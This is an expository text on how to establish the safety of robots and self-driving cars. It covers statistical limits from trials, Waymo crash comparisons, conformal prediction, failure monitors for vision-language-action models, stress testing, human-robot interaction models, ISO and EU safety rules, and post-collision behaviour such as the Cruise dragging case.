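Suppose the 300 warehouse trials used only ten shelf positions, with 30 runs at each, and the position alone decides whether the robot succeeds. The team then has ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%.

The conditions of the trials must also match those of later use. If all 300 trials took place in daylight but a tenth of later runs are at night, the robot could fail in every night run, for an overall failure rate of about 10%, without contradicting the test results.

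The policy must also stay the same. Clean runs by an old version do not count towards the limit for a retrained one, unless there is separate evidence that the two behave alike. Choosing among versions can cause a subtler error. If a team tests 20 versions that each fail in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure. The team might then release that version with a claimed failure rate below 1%, although its true rate is 1%, the same as the others.

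The formula also leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Suppose that, from proofs and component tests, they are 90% sure that a robot practically never fails, and otherwise expect a failure rate of 1%. After 300 runs without a failure, they can be 99.5% sure that it practically never fails. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends this kind of reasoning because nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The result depends on the initial 90%, which needs its own justification.

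### Test miles and driving records

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applied these formulas to self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

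Injuries and minor crashes are more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough. On a mailing list, one engineer calculated from the RAND figures that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough for crashes. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most and counts crashes regardless of fault.

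| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures in the top row imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain this gap. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of 3, the reduction would be about 85%. The human rate for "any reported injury" includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction in that category would still be about 74%.

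Waymo's distance is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate that includes motorways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its figures cover only surface streets in cities with little snow, and they combine all software versions, so they don't directly establish the crash rate of the newest one. The human drivers used for comparison include people who were drunk, tired or distracted. No mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers alone, so the record cannot show how Waymo compares with them.

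An independent study reached a similar conclusion from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles according to Smart Cities Dive, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower than the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

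The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two crashes on average. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage, so the evidence covers only a company that chose to release its data.

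### Conformal prediction step by step

Testing can also bound the error of a single prediction. Conformal prediction uses past errors to construct an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, whatever model made the prediction.

For the shelf robot's camera, engineers could collect 99 images from separate runs, measure the true distance with a laser each time, and sort the errors by size. To get 95% coverage, they take the 95th smallest, say 2.1 centimetres. For each new image, the software reports the camera's estimate plus or minus 2.1 centimetres.

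This works because a new error from the same conditions as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it lands in one of the top five places, which happens at most 5% of the time. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the camera need not be accurate, though an inaccurate camera produces wide intervals. Successive images from one run violate exchangeability because glare in one image makes glare in the next more likely. To cover a whole run, engineers can use the largest error in each run as a single score.

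The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and over conditions. With a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically lies between about 93% and 97%. Coverage can also vary between conditions. Suppose engineers aim for 90% coverage and a tenth of images contain glare. An interval of 2 centimetres might cover every image without glare and none with it. Coverage would then be exactly 90%, even though the interval fails when the robot most needs it. Engineers can calibrate separately for images with glare, but only if they have enough of them and the software can recognise glare.

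Closing the loop can break the symmetry. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera while the robot stops half a metre from the shelf. Because the resulting interval is narrow, they conclude that the robot can safely stop at 20 centimetres, but at that distance the camera is out of focus and errors reach 6 centimetres. Using the interval has changed the behaviour for which it was valid. Recalibrating at the new distance gives a wider interval, which may change the stopping distance again. The guarantee applies only once the interval and the behaviour it leads to have been calibrated together.

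Adaptive conformal inference widens the prediction interval after each miss and narrows it after each success. This controls the long-run share of misses even when conditions change, but the interval may widen only after a miss has caused a collision.

### Failure monitors for robot policies

A failure monitor computes a risk score while a policy runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many recent monitors are small networks that use the internal signals of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and developers often set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. With a 5% target for false alarms, a properly calibrated monitor raises one in at most 5% of later successful runs on average, if conditions stay the same.

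This guarantee does not cover missed failures. A monitor that outputs random scores can meet it while catching only about 5% of failures, so engineers have to measure how many failures a monitor catches.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors. One scores the current camera images, and the other predicts how the proposed action chunk will change the situation and scores the predicted result. The system raises an alarm if either monitor does, so if each has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, their combined rate is at most 10%. In four simulated settings, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm) was 0.80, where 0.5 is chance level. In failed runs, the first alarm came on average 40% of the way through, with missed failures counted as 100%.

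Liu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real robot running π0.5. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The best competing monitors reached 0.69, 0.89 and 0.80, so the advantage on these tasks was small. ReAP recorded its alarms without changing what the robot did, so these results do not show whether stopping or replanning after an alarm would have prevented the failures.

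An accuracy of 0.80 is also less useful when failures are rare. In the real-robot tests, the policy failed in 25 to 50% of runs. Suppose instead that it fails in 5% of runs, and that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

The timing of alarms depends partly on the training labels. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) points out that developers usually label a whole run as a success or a failure. A monitor trained on these labels learns to treat the normal beginning of a failed run as part of the failure, and may raise the alarm too early or too late. Ma and colleagues instead marked the moment when each failure began. To save work, they first trained the monitor on rough signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movements, and then used precise labels only for the runs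 where it was most uncertain.

Changed conditions can make a calibrated threshold useless. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested an existing monitor, SAFE, on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0 as the policy, SAFE scored 0.41, averaged over a range of thresholds. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised this to 0.54. But a trivial monitor that always predicts failure scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved monitor scored 0.81 and the trivial one 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the added runs are exchangeable with those in deployment, so the improvement is empirical and does not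 restore the conformal guarantee.

Gupta found that speed limit violations, a common safety check, hardly predicted failure in two of three simulated policies. A robot can move smoothly and within all limits to the wrong place. How often the joints reversed direction predicted failure much better for all three policies. However, Gupta calculated this measure over complete runs, so the result does not show how early it could give a warning.

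A monitor can also act on its own alarms. In Sun, Guo and colleagues' (2026) *Pre-VLA*, a network checks each action chunk before the robot executes it and has the policy generate another if it rejects the first. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. The checker let through 2% of invalid chunks. If a policy proposed 50 invalid chunks and the checker's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 64%. "Invalid" here also means that a learned estimate of an action's value was low, so an invalid chunk is not necessarily harmful. Each check took 184 milliseconds, longer than the entire 127-millisecond delay that Wu and colleagues measured on a robot running π0.5.

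### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Most runs in ordinary testing cover easy situations. Stress testing concentrates on difficult ones, such as glare, worn wheels or a shelf in an unusual place, and can use the same search methods as the falsifiers described earlier. It finds problems that developers can fix. But 50 collisions found this way do not show that collisions are common, because the search was designed to find them.

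To turn such results into a failure rate, engineers need to know how often the difficult conditions occur. Suppose strong glare occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the shelf robot never fails without it. If the robot hits the shelf in 100 of 200 simulated runs with glare, the estimated collision rate is 0.5 times 1/10,000, or 5 in 100,000 runs. Ordinary simulation would need about 4 million runs to estimate this rate with the same precision.

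Importance sampling generalises this calculation. Engineers draw conditions c from a distribution q(c) that makes failures frequent, although in real use the conditions follow p(c). They then estimate the failure rate as the average of

failure(c) · p(c)/q(c)

where failure(c) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The weight p(c)/q(c) corrects for how much more often the tests include each condition.

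Another method, splitting, divides a rare event into more frequent stages. If 1% of simulated runs come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, engineers can restart the simulation many times from those states with new disturbances. If 1% of the restarted runs end in a collision, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000.

Both methods make simulation more efficient, but neither supplies p(c). If glare occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, the collision rate in the example is ten times the estimate, however many runs the engineers simulate. The estimate can also look precise while missing a whole type of failure. If the robot fails on wet floors and q(c) never includes them, the average leaves those failures out. A simulator with wrong friction or unrealistic images gives the wrong value for failure(c).

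Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software handles situations that kill people, but it doesn't establish a crash rate. It also doesn't show whether the software would cause kinds of crashes that human drivers would not, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

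### Robustness tests for vision-language-action models

Robustness benchmarks apply selected changes to tasks that a VLA can already perform. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a model called w²VLA succeeded in 88.6% of runs without changes.

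| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Sensor noise | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Background | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Lighting | 88.6% | 87.0% |
| Object layout | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Camera position | 88.6% | 9.8% |

The average after these changes is 71%, but the robot almost always fails when the camera moves. That failure matters for a household robot, whose head-mounted camera moves all the time, but may not matter for a factory robot whose camera is bolted to a wall.

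Other models share this problem. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites LIBERO-Plus results in which camera changes reduced success from over 90% to below 30%. Other weaknesses vary between models. Sensor noise lowered w²VLA's success rate by only half a percentage point, but it lowered π0.5's from 96.9% to 86.7% and that of OpenVLA-OFT, another widely used model, by 20.4 points.

The way a benchmark applies its changes also affects what the scores mean. In w²VLA, a separate planner translates the instruction into standard terms before the network that chooses actions receives it, so the unchanged score for new wording reflects the planner. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus moves the scene camera but not the wrist camera. A policy that relies on its wrist camera can therefore score well even if it can't handle a new view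 of the scene.

*Colosseum V2* (2026) tests policies under 19 kinds of changes, including changes to the physical properties of objects. Its wording tests replace the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, or random words, or remove it entirely. If a policy completes the original task without an instruction, its success with a paraphrase is poor evidence that it understands language.

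Most of these tests apply one change at a time, but combinations of changes can be much harder, as the *VLA-GAUGE* results at the beginning show.

### When testing is better evidence than a proof

A benchmark score averages performance over a chosen mix of conditions. A worst-case guarantee covers every condition in its uncertainty set, however rare, and none outside it. A policy with a 99% success rate may fail every time in one particular situation, so its score does not imply a worst-case guarantee. A policy with a proven guarantee may still score poorly if the benchmark includes conditions that the proof's assumptions exclude.

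A proof and a set of tests can still support the same practical claim, such as a limit on how often the shelf robot hits the shelf. The proof rules out collisions in every run where its assumptions hold, so the collision rate cannot exceed the rate at which they fail. If engineers can say only that the assumptions fail in at most 5% of runs, the proof limits the collision rate to 5%. Then 300 runs without a collision under representative conditions are better evidence, because they give a limit of 1% without assuming anything about friction or camera errors.

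The proof is stronger if its assumptions fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, since testing would need 300,000 clean runs to reach the same limit. But if engineers can only show that the assumptions are this reliable by testing them, they need just as many runs. A proof reduces the testing needed when its assumptions have other support. For example, a motor cannot exceed the torque its power supply allows, and data on a camera's errors may come from thousands of robots doing different jobs, if their viewing conditions are comparable. Little such support exists for a VLA in an unfamiliar kitchen, so representative trials are usually better evidence, even though they cannot rule out a rare disaster.

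## When people are part of the loop

Trials are representative only while people behave as they did during the trials, and people change their behaviour around robots. Unlike a bump in the floor, which stays the same whatever the shelf robot does, a person in the aisle watches the robot, predicts where it will go and chooses a path accordingly. The person therefore acts as a second controller in the loop, one the engineer did not design.

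A person's prediction of a robot's motion can be fatally wrong. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them. The worker watched two complete cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm came down on the worker's head. The two uneventful cycles may have made the spot look safe.

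People also change their habits as they learn how a robot behaves. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball modelled a street crossing as a game of chicken. Once pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always give way, they have less reason to wait. People learn the same thing about a warehouse robot that always stops, so first-week measurements of how closely they step in front of it may be wrong by the tenth week.

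### Four models of a person

The robot in the earlier braking example drives at 2 metres per second and has to start braking 0.8 metres from a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 to stop. A person who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds, so the robot has to start braking at 1.76 metres. For a robot speed of v, the distance is

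D(v) = (v²/8 + 0.1v + 0.1) + 1.6 · (0.1 + v/4) = v²/8 + 0.5v + 0.26

The first bracket is the old calculation, and the rest is how far the person walks before the robot stops. If the robot decides to brake based on an image 0.3 seconds old, the distance at 2 metres per second rises to 2.48 metres.

This calculation uses the worst case for the person's behavior. In other models, the person moves less or cooperates more, so the robot can brake later. The figures in the last three rows are illustrative.

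| Model | Assumption about the person | Braking starts at | What it proves | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | walks at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction | 1.76 m | the robot is at rest before any contact | the person runs |
| Probabilistic | covers at most 0.4 m in 99% of encounters | 1.2 m | the same, in at least 99% of encounters | people's habits change |
| Game-theoretic | sees the robot and stops after 0.3 s | 1.28 m | the same, for anyone who responds as modelled | the person is looking at a phone |
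| Rules of conduct | waits behind a marked line | 0.8 m from the line | no collision while everyone obeys the rules | a visitor does not know the rule |

The worst-case model does not require a theory of what people want, but it does not rule out contact, because a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped. The limit on a person's speed is also an assumption. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the robot would have to start braking when the person is 3.2 metres away.

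A probabilistic model learns from recordings how people usually move. With 500 encounters a day and a 99% bound, someone will still move farther than predicted about five times a day, though few of these cases have to end in a collision. The recordings also show how people moved around a robot that kept its old distance. If it starts braking later, people may respond differently, and the 99% bound may no longer hold. The camera calibrated at one distance and used at another had the same problem.

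Game-theoretic models include the person's response to the robot. The engineer writes a reward function for the person, calculates the person's best response to each possible robot plan, and has the robot choose the plan with the best combined result. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used this method in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Their simulated car backed up slightly at an intersection to encourage a human driver to go first, although nobody had programmed it to do so. But a plan that relies on the person's response can be unsafe if the person doesn't respond. If the robot in the table starts braking at 1.28 metres and the person keeps walking, the robot may still be moving at 0.9 metres per second when they collide.

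The best-known rules of conduct are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS requires a car to keep a safe distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, give way even to drivers who wrongly take the right of way, be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule has the same form as the following-distance condition in the KeYmaera X proof. If all road users obey the rules, no collisions occur. A car that obeys them never causes a collision, although others can still hit it.

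A rule about how people behave can let a robot drive much faster. Suppose the robot drives past the end of a shelf, where someone could step out 1 metre ahead. Under the worst-case model, it may drive at no more than 1.15 metres per second. If people always wait at a line on the floor, it may drive at 2.31 metres per second. But if someone ignores the line and walks towards a robot moving at that speed, the robot can hit them at about 1.75 metres per second. RSS would determine who was at fault, which matters to insurers and courts but does not reduce the injury.

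### How caution can stop a robot

At a density of one person per square metre, the nearest person is on average about half a metre away. Under the worst-case formula, the robot may then move at up to 0.43 metres per second. If its information is 0.3 seconds old, it needs 0.58 metres of clearance even at almost zero speed, so it is not allowed to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

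Predicting each person's motion more accurately can still leave the planner without a safe path. Suppose two people walk side by side towards the robot and fill a corridor. A perfect forecast of how they would walk without the robot leaves no gap, so the planner finds no way through. But the two would move aside a little as the robot approached. Trautman and Krause concluded that the planner has to predict people and robot together, including how they make room for each other.

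Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested this in a university cafeteria, in 488 runs with several planners and with people steering the robot remotely (*Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, 2015). At densities near one person per square metre, their best cooperative planner performed about as well as the remote operators. A planner that predicted people's movements without modelling cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler planner that only reacted to the people around it was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

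Cooperative prediction was therefore safer in practice than a model that ignored cooperation, but it has no worst-case proof of safety. It relies on people to make room, and someone who is blind, distracted or carrying a large box may not. A worst-case safety filter would restore the proof but could make the robot freeze again. In a dense crowd, the remaining option is a robot so slow and light that touching someone does little harm.

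### Oscillation and co-adaptation

Suppose a remote operator steers a robot back to a line. If x is the distance from the line and the operator's correction is proportional to x, with a total delay of τ, then

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

As with the delayed adaptive controller described earlier, this loop is stable only if k·τ is below π/2. With a human delay of 0.3 seconds, k must stay below about 5.2 per second. If the video link and the robot add another 0.3 seconds, the limit falls to about 2.6 per second. An operator who learned to steer with k = 3 without the extra delay would now overshoot by more with each correction. A frightened operator may also respond more strongly, which makes the overshoot worse.

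Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. Since the 1960s they have described skilled pilots with the crossover model of Duane McRuer and colleagues, in which pilots adjust their responses until they and the aircraft together behave roughly like the equation above. If the aircraft then changes, the pilot's learned response may no longer suit it. Large corrections alone can cause such a change, because control surfaces moving at their maximum speed fall behind the pilot's commands. In February 1989, the first prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing after an oscillation of this kind.

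Two learners can also destabilise each other. Suppose a robot hands cups to a person, and e is the gap between where the robot offers the cup and where the person reaches. After each attempt, the robot corrects a fraction r of the gap and the person a fraction h, so the next gap is (1 − r − h) · e. If only the robot adapts, with r = 1.2, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size after each attempt. If only the person adapts, with h = 1, it disappears after one attempt. If both adapt at these rates, the gap grows by 20% per attempt, because each corrects for the other's old position. A test with a dummy would not reveal this, because a dummy doesn't adapt. A real person would probably notice and wait, but then the outcome depends on the person.

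A handover depends less on habit when the robot checks the person's state before acting. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that hands a table leg to a person during assembly. It hands over the leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right, and researchers checked this behaviour with formal verification and simulation. A person can still get used to the exact tug that makes a robot let go, so an update that changes the required tug can lead to dropped parts even if the new version is safe for someone new to the robot.

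### Handing control back, and trusting too much

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the robot cannot cope. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of a simulated car on a motorway. Urgency would shorten these times, but even in 1.9 seconds a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3.8 metres. Human takeover can help a robot that is stuck, but it cannot replace automatic braking when a collision is less than a second away.

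People may also fail to step in. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participant had used to enter the building. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture, and only two left the way they had come.

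All 13 participants followed the robot, so we can say with 95% confidence that at least 79% of people would follow such a robot. The share could be lower in a real fire, because some participants may have guessed that this one was staged. Even so, "a person supervises the robot" is an assumption like any other in a proof, and it needs a measured rate at which supervisors notice errors and act in time.

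### Keeping distance and limiting force

ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. In the second part, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, including the arm, tool, workpiece and program, can be validated as collaborative. For example, replacing a sponge with a knife may make a harmless arm dangerous.

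*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three capabilities that let people and robots work together. With hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but must not injure them.

Separation monitoring uses a calculation like the one that gave 1.76 metres, with further terms, including one for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If a laser scanner near the floor detects only legs, and an outstretched hand can be 0.85 metres ahead of them, the distance grows to 2.61 metres. Software can also check the distance while the robot runs. Farrell and colleagues describe such a monitor for a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse.

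Force limits are meant for cases where separation fails. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by Germany's statutory accident insurers, collisions can't be ruled out when people and robots work together. The limits are therefore based on the threshold of pain or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against different parts of volunteers' bodies.

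A simple model connects force to speed. If a robot of effective mass m bumps into a body part of mass M that gives way like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

F = v · √(μk), with μ = m·M/(m + M)

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), whose requirements ISO has largely moved into the new standard, models the chest as a mass of 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and limits the force of a brief push to 280 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms stays within this limit up to 0.63 metres per second, and a 60-kilogram robot only up to 0.36 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the 60-kilogram robot would exert about 1,550 newtons, more than five times the limit, so at that speed it has to stay away from people. If the chest is pinned against a wall, the limit is only 140 newtons. Pressure has separate limits because a sharp edge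 can injure with little force.

The separation calculation is a binding part of ISO 10218-2, while the contact limits are in an annex for guidance. The standard covers only industrial workplaces. It excludes places open to the public and the hazards of a robot that drives around.

ISO 10218-1 now has a category for weak robots, called Class I. Ferraro and colleagues explain that a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms and can neither exceed 250 millimetres per second nor push with more than 50 newtons, even if its software fails, so these limits hold whatever the policy does. On a contact area of half a square centimetre, 50 newtons produce a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the thresholds for pain. The classification does not cover the tool, so whoever builds the application still has to assess it.

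Because these robots can do less harm, their safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops, are allowed to fail more often. For the stronger Class II robots, one permitted option is a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 in 10 million hours. At that limit, a single robot running continuously would have such a failure about once in 258 years, and a fleet of 1,000 could have almost four a year. These figures cover failures of the safety hardware and its monitoring, but not cases where a camera network works as built and still fails to recognise someone crouching behind a box.

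### Rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It sets extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
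- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.
- The manufacturer must assess in advance the hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- Changes that the machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it learns, must not create a hazard.

The last two resemble an approach from adaptive control, in which designers fix in advance which parameters may change and prove safety for every permitted combination. Where relevant, the robot must also respond appropriately to people, for example through words, gestures or body movement. It must also tell operators what it will do next and why, so that they don't have to infer its next move from the last two cycles.

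According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery, two of which involve self-evolving machine learning in a safety function. Those two cover a learned person detector that triggers the brakes and keeps adapting in use, but not a robot whose VLA chooses the actions while a conventional scanner and brake circuit protect people. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety function, as a Simplex design does. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so manufacturers could dispute whether a detector with fixed weights counts.

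The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. They must apply by 2 August 2028, but EUROGIP notes that the effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. There are also no harmonised standards yet for AI under the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers know the goals but have no agreed test for them.

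### A robot that falls when its power is cut

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall. If a rigid humanoid 1.7 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly, is leaning 5 degrees when its motors lose power and its feet do not slip, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at 7 metres per second. Real knees and hips would buckle and change the fall. The separation distance would have to be about 3.7 metres to keep a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second clear of the fall, even though the robot was standing still. That is more than twice the distance for the wheeled robot driving at 2 metres per second.

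Several requirements of the Machinery Regulation are hard for such a robot to meet. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over during any action, and a power failure must not create a hazard. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors.

The regulation also allows an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered and the control system monitors that the machine remains still. It lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch or sit down before its motors switch off. Where current technology cannot meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible.

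Crouching is a closed-loop manoeuvre that needs power, working joints and a correct tilt estimate. It may therefore fail when it is needed most, such as when the battery dies or the tilt sensor breaks. A second battery, a separate tilt sensor and joints that resist motion without power would make it more dependable. In a Simplex design, engineers would also have to prove that the robot can crouch from every state in which the main controller may act. A humanoid carrying a heavy box may be unable to crouch in mid-stride.

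Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to the original proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. ISO is now drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. A second part on complete applications is to follow.

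Regulators in the United States are at an earlier stage. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the federal institute for workplace safety research published eight questions in November, including which hazards matter most to workers, but proposed no new rules.

### After first contact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

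By default, the software pulled the car over after a minor collision to clear the road. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise published in January 2024, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. A camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise or track her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after similar crashes, and later admitted that it had given the federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging.

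A proof that a robot avoids collisions would not have covered the second movement. Such proofs assume that the robot starts in the safe set and show that it never leaves, so they don't apply to a robot that has already hit someone. Behaviour after contact needs a separate requirement, such as "do not move while a person may be under the car", and evidence that the sensors can detect this situation. The software's estimate of the situation is also least trustworthy just after a collision, because the impact can damage sensors and leave a person only partly visible to the cameras.

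Standing still would have prevented the dragging, but it is not always the safest response. If an arm has pinned someone against a table, it should back off, because an emergency stop that locks its joints keeps the pressure on. If the person's sleeve is caught in the gripper, backing off pulls the person along. Joints that people can move by hand when the power is off help in both cases, as long as the arm does not sag under its own weight.
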